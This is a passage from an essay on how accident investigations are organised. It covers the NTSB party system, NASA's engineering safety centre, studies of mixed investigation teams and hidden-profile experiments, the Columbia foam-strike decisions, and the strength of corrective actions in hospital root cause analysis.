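Outside organisations, which the NTSB calls parties, supply further experts to work under the group chairs. The FAA is a party to every aviation investigation by law, and the NTSB chooses the rest for their expertise. Pilots help the operations group, for instance, while manufacturers' engineers help with structures, systems and engines. According to the NTSB, the groups spend from a few days to several weeks at the scene, then continue investigating elsewhere. The powerplants group may go to a factory to see an engine taken apart, and the operations group may visit the airline's training base.

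Each chair then writes a factual report, and the parties in the group check it for accuracy before it goes into a public file. After that, NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties, although any party can submit its own proposed findings to the file. The Board's five members, nominated by the President for fixed terms, settle the final report at a public meeting where the parties may not address them. The NTSB also does not let lawyers, insurers or people suing over the accident serve as parties.

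This arrangement creates a conflict of interest. The company that built an engine usually knows the most about how it might fail, and has a lot to lose if the engine did fail. In 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off the coast of New York. Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank. It later emerged that Boeing had studied this danger in military versions of the 747 and had not handed over the study. Investigators who depend on a company for its records can miss such a study whether the company hides it or fails to find it.

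Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had chaired the subcommittee overseeing the NTSB, defended the system in an interview with Salon (1999). He said he could not recall a party being caught withholding information. He thought the conflicts of interest keep people honest, because each party has to convince the others, all of whom want to avoid blame themselves.

Rivals on an investigation team should be good at checking each other's reading of evidence that several of them can see. An airline would want to challenge a manufacturer's reading of a broken turbine blade, for example. But rivals have no reason to challenge a belief they all share, and they can't ask for a document they don't know exists. The operators at Three Mile Island could not have cited the warnings in the manufacturer's internal memos, because nobody had passed those warnings on to the plants.

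NTSB chairman Jim Hall asked the research organisation RAND to examine the agency's ability to investigate major accidents. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) concluded that the party system works well under most circumstances, despite conflicts that could damage, or appear to damage, the integrity of an investigation. It also found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. Poor facilities make the conflicts worse, because an agency that cannot test a part itself has to rely more on the company that made it.

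Excluding the parties from the analysis protects the conclusions better than it protects the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* raised concerns that the NTSB relies heavily on experts with a stake in the outcome to gather facts, and that industry lobbies over the wording of its findings. Still, being a party does not seem to secure lenient findings. The FAA is always a party, yet the NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Potomac collision listed the FAA's own helicopter route first.

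Replacing the parties' experts with government staff would be expensive. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, a journalistic investigation of the NTSB's independence, reports that the agency has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. It would be cheaper to have an independent specialist check the evidence that only one party can supply.

### The NASA Engineering and Safety Center

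The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) draws most of its specialists from elsewhere in the agency. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Later that year, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, set up the NESC at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. He said the disaster had shown that NASA needed to verify its engineering and safety standards independently.

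The NESC's permanent core is small compared with the pool of people it can call on. In 2023, about 1,100 specialists were available through its technical discipline teams (NASA, 2023). About 20 of these teams cover subjects such as materials, software, propulsion, human factors and nondestructive evaluation (inspecting a part without damaging it). A senior expert called a Technical Fellow assembles and leads each team.

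A review board decides whether to approve each request for an independent assessment. NASA said at the outset that it would set priorities by technical risk, the need for independence and how much the NESC could add. Specialists then do the testing or analysis, and the board has to approve the final report. Its members come from different NASA centres, programmes and branches of engineering. Each field centre also has a local NESC representative, so engineers can raise concerns with someone nearby.

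The NESC is independent of the programmes whose work it examines, so an NESC engineer who doubts a heat shield does not report to the manager whose launch date depends on it. *Purpose, Principles, and Challenges of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center* describes its role as identifying and resolving engineering problems and taking them to senior management, particularly when technical opinions differ.

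The specialists are less varied than the list of disciplines suggests. Of the 1,100, 73 per cent worked for NASA, 21 per cent for industry and 4 per cent for universities. The rest were consultants or worked for other government agencies. People from ten NASA centres differ in experience, but they may share assumptions about how NASA tests things, and some of the industry experts probably work for its contractors. Almost all the disciplines are branches of engineering or physical science. That expertise suits questions such as why char broke off a capsule, but the NESC seems less well equipped to investigate why an organisation lost an earlier generation's knowledge of the material.

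NASA's *A Look Back* reports that the NESC had carried out more than 850 assessments by its fifteenth year. That averages more than one a week, which shows that people use the centre but not how many accidents it has prevented.

The NTSB's borrowed experts know the equipment well but have a stake in the findings, while the NESC's experts have less at stake in any one programme but may need time to learn what its engineers already know. An organisation investigating itself can combine the two approaches by having the people who built the system supply and check the facts while specialists from elsewhere lead the analysis.

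### Twenty-seven teams at three nuclear plants

The best direct evidence on the make-up of investigation teams comes from John Carroll, Jenny Rudolph and Sachi Hatakenaka, who began studying such teams in the late 1990s. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, writes that a typical nuclear plant identified more than 2,000 problems a year, 90 per cent of which it would have ignored a decade earlier. Individuals investigated most of these problems, and the plants used mixed teams only for the few that were especially serious, persistent or hard to explain, or that went beyond any one department's knowledge.

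The plants also had practical reasons for mixing the teams. A team with a member from the maintenance department gets information from maintenance staff more easily, and they find its report more credible when it is time to make changes.

Carroll, Hatakenaka and Rudolph (2002), in *Problem Investigation in High-Hazard Industries*, examined 27 teams at three plants. They surveyed team members and the managers who received the reports, and coded each report for the quality of its analysis and recommendations. The deeper and more creative reports tended to come from teams with more training and investigation experience, and from teams whose members had more varied work experience. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Organizational Learning in Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), which also covers 27 teams at three plants, reports deeper and more creative analyses from teams whose members came from a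 wider range of departments.

The two papers appear to describe the same teams, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The sample is also small. With 27 teams, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the study could easily have missed modest effects, and those it did detect may look larger than they are. Plants might also have given their most varied teams the most complicated problems, which leave more room for deep analysis. The researchers coded the reports but did not check whether accidents became rarer afterwards, so a deep report can still be wrong.

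A mixed team can also produce a shallow report. In one case studied by Carroll and colleagues, a nuclear plant sent three men to change light bulbs, and one of them fell ten feet through the roof of a shed. A team from several disciplines investigated. It noticed signs of a local culture of risk-taking but concluded that the accident happened because the workers and their supervisor had not followed the accident-prevention manual. Its recommendations included a full-time safety person, more detailed guidelines and counselling for everyone involved. The team apparently did not ask why the job had seemed routine to so many people. The researchers describe the plant as trying to strengthen its control over how people worked, which probably influenced the team's conclusion more than its mix of disciplines did.

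### How managers received the reports

Investigators rated their reports more highly when they had found failed barriers and lessons that applied elsewhere in the plant. Managers preferred reports with strong corrective actions and reports by teams with experience of investigations. Both groups gave higher ratings when the team had good access to information.

Carroll found that the handover from investigation teams to managers often went badly. Managers tended to wait for a draft instead of working with the team. They sometimes weakened the recommendations, merged them into other projects or refused them because of cost. Many managers thought the teams were unrealistic, and the teams thought the managers were defensive. Some of the refusals were presumably sensible, because a team that studies one event for weeks does not have to weigh its remedy against everything else the plant needs.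 But Carroll observed that negotiations over the final report tended to be about authority rather than reasoning. A member of the team that investigated the fall said the team had written three drafts, and someone in upper management had disagreed with each one until the plant manager stepped in.

Teams that included a manager or supervisor were better at reaching a shared understanding with the managers who received the report. That is a good reason to include one, but an operator may be less frank about having ignored a rule when a manager is in the room. At the petrochemical plant, teams instead presented facts and causes without recommending anything, and the managers had to work out the remedies together. Facilitators had coached the managers in private to be less defensive. The results were still mixed. The plant introduced a new process for reviewing changes, and six months later one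 team member said people now took it seriously, while another called it "just a lot of talk".

### Hong and Page's theorem

People often cite a mathematical argument for varied teams in general. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each searcher had three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. The searcher tried each step, moved whenever it led to a higher number, and stopped when none of the three did. The next team member then continued from there.

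A team of ten searchers picked at random averaged about 94.5 out of 100, while a team of the ten who did best on their own averaged about 92.6. The best individuals tended to use similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, when teams are drawn from a very large pool of searchers, a large enough random team will almost certainly outperform a team of the same size made up of the top performers. The proof assumes that no single searcher always finds the best answer, and that wherever the search gets stuck short of it, at least one type of searcher can make progress. The pool contains many copies of each type, so as it grows, the team of top performers fills up with copies of the single best type, while the random team almost certainly includes every type it needs.

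In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the paper's theorem was false as stated and had little content once corrected. The theorem compares copies of one imperfect searcher with a team that, by assumption, contains someone who can improve on any wrong answer. She also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of adding randomness to a search, which computer scientists already knew.

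Thompson's criticism is largely right about how much the theorem proves, though a simple result can still be useful. The simulation's random numbers are a more practical problem, because they make skill at one search a poor guide to skill at the next. In a 2019 paper, Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues made neighbouring numbers similar. Skill then carried over better from one problem to another, and teams of the best performers did better.

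Accident investigation is more like the second case, because a metallurgist who has examined a hundred broken parts is better at examining the next one. The theorem's searchers also always know when they have found a higher number, whereas investigators often cannot tell whether a new explanation is better than the old one. So the theorem doesn't support choosing investigators at random, but it does support the idea that the four best metallurgists may be a worse team than the best metallurgist and three good people from other fields.

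### What studies of ordinary teams found

Hans van Dijk, Marloes van Engen and Daan van Knippenberg combined 146 studies of diversity and team performance in *Defying conventional wisdom* (2012). They separated diversity in job-related traits, such as education and professional function, from diversity in demographic traits, such as age, sex and ethnicity. The conventional view was that job-related diversity helps teams and demographic diversity harms them.

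Both kinds of diversity were only weakly related to performance. The average correlations were below 0.1, which means that differences in diversity accounted for less than about 1 per cent of the variation in performance. Demographic diversity looked harmful mainly where people had rated the teams subjectively, which suggests that some of the apparent harm came from biased ratings. Job-related diversity was more favourably related to performance in innovative work than in routine work.

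Finding an unknown cause is closer to innovative work, so the job-related result is mildly encouraging for investigations. The effect could well be larger than average there, because an investigation team without a maintenance engineer may lack essential evidence, whereas a sales team rarely lacks essential evidence because one specialist is missing. But this is an inference from how investigations work. The research gives no good reason to expect demographic variety alone to improve or worsen a causal analysis, though it may matter in particular cases, for example if witnesses speak more freely to someone who shares their first language.

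An average near zero can also hide teams that benefited and teams that suffered. For *Sensemaking and Diversity in High Reliability Teams*, Alturki (2020) interviewed 57 technicians from 17 teams in the Saudi petrochemical industry, some highly diverse and some not. He concluded that differences among members did not themselves help or harm how a team handled unexpected events. The effect depended on how members viewed and used those differences, and on whether the leader was fair, showed trust and resolved conflicts. He studied working crews rather than investigation teams and relied on their own accounts, but his conclusion fits the light bulb case, where a varied team did not lead to a searching report.

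### Full members or occasional advisers

A team does not need a full-time member from every relevant field. Training slides from EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, suggest bringing in subject experts only for analysis sessions of about two hours each. This keeps the team small and makes it harder for an expert to steer the whole investigation towards a favourite explanation or away from their own department.

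The drawback is that someone has to know which expert to call. If the heater investigators had started by assuming the operators were to blame, they might never have invited a cleaning specialist. Also, an adviser who attends for two hours will answer just the question they are asked, and may miss a remark from another department that would have changed their answer.

A sensible compromise is to give full membership to people whose evidence could change which questions the team asks, and to consult others as questions arise. For most events, the full members should include someone who does the work, someone who maintains or builds the equipment, and a trained investigator from outside the department. The person who does the work should usually come from a different shift, so that nobody investigates their own actions. A statistician could join for an afternoon if the question is how often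 something happens, but should probably join at the start if the main evidence is a large set of records.

Each extra member also adds less than the one before. In the example of the generalists, a fifth person raises the chance of finding the cause from 87 to 92 per cent at best. The gain will probably be smaller if that person has the same training as someone already on the team, so a better choice would be someone from a field that nobody on the team knows.

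## How a mixed team shares evidence and handles dissent

Adding the right specialist to a team helps only if the others hear what that person knows. People tend to discuss information they all already have, so a team can choose the wrong explanation even when its members have all the evidence they need between them.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a situation in which a group's combined facts favour one answer, but each member's own share of them favours another. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example that can easily be adapted to investigations. Suppose three investigators must choose between two explanations, A and B. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven support A and four support B.

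| Who | Facts they know for A | Facts they know for B | Explanation they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investigator | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Second investigator | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| Third investigator | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | A |

If they voted now, they would be unanimous and wrong. Discussion ought to correct the mistake, but a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. Suppose each investigator has a 0.3 chance of mentioning any fact they know. A shared fact then comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.7^3, or about 0.66, while a fact that only one person knows comes up with a probability of 0.3. On average, the team will hear

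- for A: 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 ≈ 2.5 facts
- for B: 4 × 0.66 ≈ 2.6 facts

The discussion slightly favours B, even though nobody is arguing unfairly. It would favour A only if each investigator mentioned more than about 38 per cent of what they know. A careful listener could notice that every fact new to them supports A, but people don't seem to listen this way.

In the experiment, groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president, one of whom had twice as many good points as the others. When every member had read all the information, 15 of 18 groups (83 per cent) chose that candidate. When his good points were divided among the members, only 7 of 38 groups (18 per cent) did, and each of those seven included at least two people who had preferred him from the start. In one version, the information was divided so that the same weaker candidate looked best to most people,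 and support for the weaker candidate rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose information was split among members were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all of it. Groups also mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by two standard deviations. They made better decisions when they mentioned more of the unshared facts, and this mattered more than how much of the discussion those facts took up. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) had similarly found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected decision quality.

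Most of these groups consisted of students, and the experimenters often took away the written descriptions before the discussion. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists overloaded and biased memories among the causes of failure, so investigators who consult their files during the discussion should do somewhat better. But their files are much longer, and they can't be sure that their combined evidence contains the answer.

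### The foam strike on *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the shuttle *Columbia* took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned, hot gas entered through the damage and destroyed the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives an almost hourly account of who knew what between those two dates.

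The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, because parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. Foam came off on most flights anyway. As with the seals on *Challenger*'s boosters, each safe return made the damage seem more normal, until managers and engineers regarded it as a repair job between flights. In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off *Atlantis*. Its commander thought hot gas might have burned through if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be underneath.

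The foam that hit *Columbia* came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation near where the tank joins the shuttle. In October 2002, foam from the same place had hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted to class the strike as an anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve it or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight.

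According to a slide at the review that cleared the next launch, lost foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. But only flights that lost foam from the ramp could show whether such a loss was dangerous, and the board found just six before *Columbia*. By the same arithmetic as for the seals, six safe outcomes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramp would keep its foam, but the ramp had lost foam on about 10 per cent of the flights with pictures clear enough to tell.

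### The engineers' analysis

The day after *Columbia*'s launch, photo analysts noticed the debris strike, which was larger than any they had seen. Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team. It had specialists in airflow, heat, structures, tiles and the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, as well as a safety representative. Its members seemed well chosen, but the team lacked the formal status such teams normally had, and no shuttle manager took charge of it.

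A Boeing engineer estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which he had used only twice before. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and nobody asked the more experienced engineers in California for help. Tests had validated Crater for debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times as large.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. For the carbon panels, a similar formula based on ice predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees. One of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that foam would do less damage than ice. Both arguments were plausible, but no test with a large piece of foam supported either. When the board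 later fired foam at a real panel, the impact made a hole about 16 inches across.

### Three requests for pictures

The engineers knew that their estimates depended heavily on where the foam had hit, and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. People made three separate requests:

- On 17 January, the head of the photo analysts asked a shuttle manager at the launch site.
- On 21 January, a United Space Alliance manager, prompted by employees on the assessment team, telephoned another shuttle manager.
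- Later that day, the team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed his own engineering managers on behalf of the whole team.

On 22 January, the first of those shuttle managers asked the Defense Department to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several colleagues whether anybody had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the assessment team wanted pictures, but according to the board, she never asked the team.

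The team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, though it was only partly that. One of its leaders heard that managers would reconsider only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was dangerous before it could get the pictures that would show whether it was. This reversed the normal burden of proof, which required engineers to show that a shuttle was safe.

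Managers cannot investigate every concern during a flight, so it was reasonable to ask for a justification. But they could have asked what the pictures would require and whether NASA could act on them. Ham believed that nothing could be done about any damage, but NASA's study after the accident found that a rescue was "challenging but feasible" if NASA had been certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight. By working around the clock, staff could have had *Atlantis* ready on 10 February, and *Columbia*'s crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February. The first request for pictures came on the second day, but by the time of the cancellation on the seventh, it may already have been too late.

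Different groups held different pieces of useful knowledge, much as in the hidden-profile experiments. The team knew how uncertain its analysis was, the California engineers knew Crater, and the military knew what its cameras could capture. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to find out about the cameras.

### How the briefing lost the uncertainty

On 24 January, the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some lined the hallway. The team stressed the uncertainties aloud, but its slides did not show them clearly. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, analysed one slide for the board. Its title said that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that Crater tended to overestimate damage. The last lines said that the foam was far outside the test data, with a volume of 1,920 cubic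 inches (an overestimate) compared with 3 in the tests. Tufte suggested a title saying that the test data showed the models to be irrelevant.

An hour later, McCormack summarised the results to Ham's team without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, its angle and where it hit, but called Crater the official tool and did not say that the team had used it far outside its range. Ham checked that the strike posed no danger to the flight and would only mean repairs afterwards. Some people listening by telephone could not hear part of the discussion. The official minutes did not mention the strike.

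The team had concluded that there was no safety problem with the shuttle. On 27 January, Rocha and several other engineers agreed with that conclusion when a manager asked them, although most of the structural engineers still wanted pictures. The engineers disagreed with management about how far to trust the analysis, but they could not express this by answering a yes-or-no question about safety. So it is too simple to say that managers overruled engineers who knew the shuttle was in danger.

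### Deference to expertise

Deference to expertise, one of the five habits of high reliability organisations, means letting the person who knows most about a question settle it. *Columbia*'s managers probably thought they were doing this when they relied on Calvin Schomburg, a respected engineer who told them the strike was only a maintenance concern. But Schomburg was an expert on tiles, not on the carbon panels, and the managers did not clearly distinguish between the two. They also did not seek other opinions after hearing one they liked.

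A team therefore has to ask what the expert has tested or seen, and whether that covers the current case. By that standard, nobody at NASA was an expert on what a large piece of foam does to a carbon panel, and the right response was to get pictures or run a test.

Deferring to rank leaves the decision to whoever is accountable for it. This suits questions such as how much risk to accept or whether to delay a launch, but seniority does not help anyone estimate the depth of a hole. Majority vote gives everyone equal weight, which works well when people are about equally good and make different mistakes. If three people are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time. But if one of them is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, the majority will be right only 79 per cent of the time, and the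 team would do better to follow the expert. It would take about 40 independent voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, to match that expert.

These calculations assume that the team knows who the expert is. In the student experiment, the majority usually prevailed even when each member had read only two of the best candidate's eight good points. Of the 25 groups in which three of the four members agreed on a candidate at the start, 24 went with the majority's choice.

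### Written judgements before discussion

An easy remedy is to have people write down what they know before they meet. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of the research, reports that people who try to recall relevant information beforehand are more likely to mention facts that only they know. It also recommends making members aware of one another's expertise.

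Writing down evidence is not enough if the rest of the team never sees it. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment privately wrote down their preferences and everything they could remember, but the researchers collected the notes without showing them to the other members. Most groups whose information was split among members still chose the wrong candidate. An investigation leader should therefore circulate the notes, and probably ask for evidence before verdicts. Once people announce their preferences, they may negotiate over those instead of discussing the evidence. In a later experiment, one group compared preferences, found that everyone agreed and made its choice without mentioning a single fact.

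That group was in a study by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. The researchers asked groups of three to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, and assigned people to groups based on which candidate each already preferred.

| What members knew and preferred | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
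| Split information; all preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Split information; members preferred different wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Split information; one member preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong, apparently because people talked for longer and brought out more of the facts. That result was barely statistically significant, and Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit. But they had tried to create disagreement by giving people different information, which did not reliably produce it, while Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used the preferences people actually stated. The Schulz-Hardt result seems the better guide, though about three-quarters of the groups in which everyone started out wrong still failed.

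### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

If nobody disagrees, a leader can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view, whatever that person believes. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as real dissent. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an extract from her book, describes an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments supposedly from three others, two of whom agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some versions, the third argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in how participants responded had to come from what they believed about the dissenter.

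Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that, in an earlier comparison, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. Their new experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. A real dissenter did better than every kind of devil's advocate they tried, including one whose real opinion matched the assigned role. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that they cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

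Other experiments had better results with devil's advocacy. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict, which might make a decision harder to carry out. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans based on opposing assumptions. Across 25 groups, devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer.

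These findings are compatible, because a devil's advocate can be better than no dissent but worse than a real dissenter. A leader should look for a real dissenter first, and the written judgements may reveal one. Someone who privately put the chance of serious damage at 20 per cent when everyone else said 1 per cent should speak early and at length. If the team has no real dissenter, the leader could bring in an outsider who has not heard the team's explanation or, as a last resort, appoint a devil's advocate.

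### Independent authority and recorded dissent

Dissent is of little use if the person who hears it has a schedule to keep. The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, a group of engineers with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This group would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant or refuse waivers, a power that the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which tests and advises, does not have. The technical authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so under this arrangement managers could not have downgraded the October 2002 foam strike to a study with a movable deadline.

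The evidence for this remedy comes from cases like *Columbia*, not from experiments. The case also shows that separate safety staff are not enough. Safety representatives attended the meetings and went along with the analysis, and NASA's most senior safety official let the shuttle managers decide whether to get pictures. An authority needs its own engineers and the habit of asking questions. Even an authority with both might have accepted the assessment team's conclusion about *Columbia*, since its engineers could easily have also believed that foam could not damage the carbon panels. Its best chance of preventing the accident would probably have been to insist on a test before the launch.

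Recording minority opinions takes less effort. NASA's project rules let people agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. When someone files a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and the dispute goes to a higher level of management. This process would have suited Rocha, who wrote an email calling the refusal of pictures "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Other members of the team told the board that they feared ridicule.

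A formal dissent still requires someone willing to sign it, and it works best when people disagree about the conclusion, which the *Columbia* engineers did not. In a situation like theirs, the team should also record how confident it is, which assumption matters most and what evidence would change the answer. The *Columbia* record could have begun by noting that the model had never been tested on anything close to this size. A manager might still have decided against pictures, but would have known this when deciding.

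### The costs of a mixed team

All this takes time. In the pilot experiment, groups with dissent talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups without it. An extra eleven minutes matters little in an investigation that lasts a year, but it could be far too long for a crew responding to a reactor leak.

Specialists also use words differently. Shuttle staff had two official labels for foam loss, "accepted risk" and "not a safety-of-flight issue". People came to use them almost interchangeably, even though only the first means that foam loss is dangerous. A team can reduce such confusion by asking each specialist what they expect to happen physically and how likely it is.

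A team that has to agree may also fail to decide, or settle on wording so vague that nobody objects. It is usually better to let a named leader decide after hearing everyone, and to record what remains in dispute. Naming a leader also helps to prevent each person from assuming that somebody else is dealing with the problem. At least two safety officials discussed the pictures of *Columbia*, but neither acted to obtain them.

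A small group of experts is likely to do better when the question belongs to one field, everyone can see all the evidence and a test can settle the answer. Two metallurgists, for example, can determine without other specialists whether a bolt cracked from fatigue. A small group is also better when speed matters, especially if its members have practised together. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found in *Group composition and decision making* that groups of strangers were the most likely to identify a culprit when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when the clues were split among members. People who knew each other pooled their information, while strangers tended to add up their separate opinions.

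An investigation can use both kinds of group. On *Columbia*, two or three experienced users of Crater could have judged whether it was suitable for such a large piece of foam, probably faster and better than the full team. Deciding how to respond required people who knew about military cameras, spacewalks and how quickly *Atlantis* could launch.

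## Turning findings into fixes, and whether accidents fall

An investigation prevents accidents only if someone then changes the equipment, the procedure or the staffing. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide for American hospitals, renamed root cause analysis "root cause analysis and action" to make this point. Hospitals had been completing analyses and then having the same accidents again.

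### Strong and weak actions

The guide ranks corrective actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted the ranking in 2001 from one that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a routine cataract operation in which a surgeon implanted the wrong artificial lens. Staff soon noticed the error, and the surgeon safely replaced the lens. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought by the surgeon and the other by an assistant, and that the double check had failed.

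| Strength | Examples in the guide | What the hospital could do about the lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Physical changes, connectors that fit only the right way, simpler or standardised processes | Install a locked store that releases a lens only if its barcode matches the patient's record |
| Intermediate | Software alerts, checklists, extra staff, fewer distractions | Use a scanner that warns of a mismatch but lets the surgeon carry on |
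| Weaker | Double checks, warning labels, new policies, ordinary training | Put up a poster reminding staff to check the lens |

The hospital chose a training programme, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital put the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had picked it.

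The locked store would probably have prevented both errors, unless the patient's record was wrong. The guide recommends at least one stronger or intermediate action per investigation, but this is easy to meet. Better documentation counts as intermediate, so the hospital's plan might have qualified. Even a strong action has to address the actual cause.

In the ranking, having two nurses calculate a dose independently is an intermediate action, but having a second nurse review the first one's calculation is a weaker action. This makes sense because a reviewer can easily repeat the first nurse's mistake.

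Strong actions can also create new dangers, a problem Peerally and colleagues call risk migration. A locked store could kill someone by delaying an emergency drug, even though the same delay would only be a nuisance before a planned cataract operation.

### How often investigations end in weak actions

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 root cause analyses from a 750-bed American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them, the investigators proposed no solutions. In the other 106, they proposed 499, according to the paper's text and tables (the abstract gives 731).

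Training was the most common solution, at 20 per cent. Reminders of existing policies made up 15 per cent, new or changed policies 9 per cent, and counselling 7 per cent, so about half of the solutions relied mainly on telling people what to do. Changes to the physical environment or computer systems made up only 9 per cent. Another 20 per cent were process changes, which could be strong if they removed a step or weak if they added one.

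In one case, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators concluded that the policy for counting sponges was effective as written and recommended re-emphasising it at staff meetings. The hospital analysed 25 cases of objects left inside patients over the eight years, and such cases kept happening.

Kellogg and colleagues attribute such repeats to the quality of the solutions. They may well be right, but they did not compare outcomes after strong and weak actions. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases is roughly one in 11,000 operations, or three a year. At that rate, even a good fix could take years to produce a detectable drop in cases.

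Peerally and colleagues suggest several reasons why investigators settle for weak actions. Hospitals usually give the work to local staff with limited expertise in designing safety measures, and set deadlines that make the report seem like the goal. Investigators may stop at a cause that is convenient for everyone. Some causes lie with equipment or drug suppliers, whom the hospital does not control. Hospitals also carry out only some of the actions they agree on, with estimates ranging from 45 to 70 per cent of them.

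Cost is presumably another reason, since a poster is cheaper than a locked store. The guide tells investigators not to let such concerns stop them from recommending the most effective action they can think of. It says the chief executive should then approve or reject the recommendation and record the reason for any rejection, which at least shows who accepted the remaining risk.

### How England's health service changed its approach

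From 2010, England's National Health Service (NHS) had a national policy called the Serious Incident Framework. Its definition of a serious incident mentioned events with great potential for learning, but the detailed criteria focused on harm, such as an unexpected or avoidable death. Every event that met these criteria required an investigation, usually within 60 working days. The bodies that commissioned the care then reviewed the investigation and closed it.

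For *Closing investigations* (2025), Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. Many felt that meeting deadlines had become the main purpose of the work. One recalled that the attitude to the coloured progress chart was "it needs to be green as opposed to anything else".

Using actual harm as the threshold for investigation also introduces outcome bias. In an invented example from the American guide, a patient takes an oxygen cylinder into a room with an MRI scanner. The magnet pulls the cylinder through the air, but it hits nobody. That threshold would exclude this event, but the guide scores it by the worst plausible outcome, a death, and requires an investigation.

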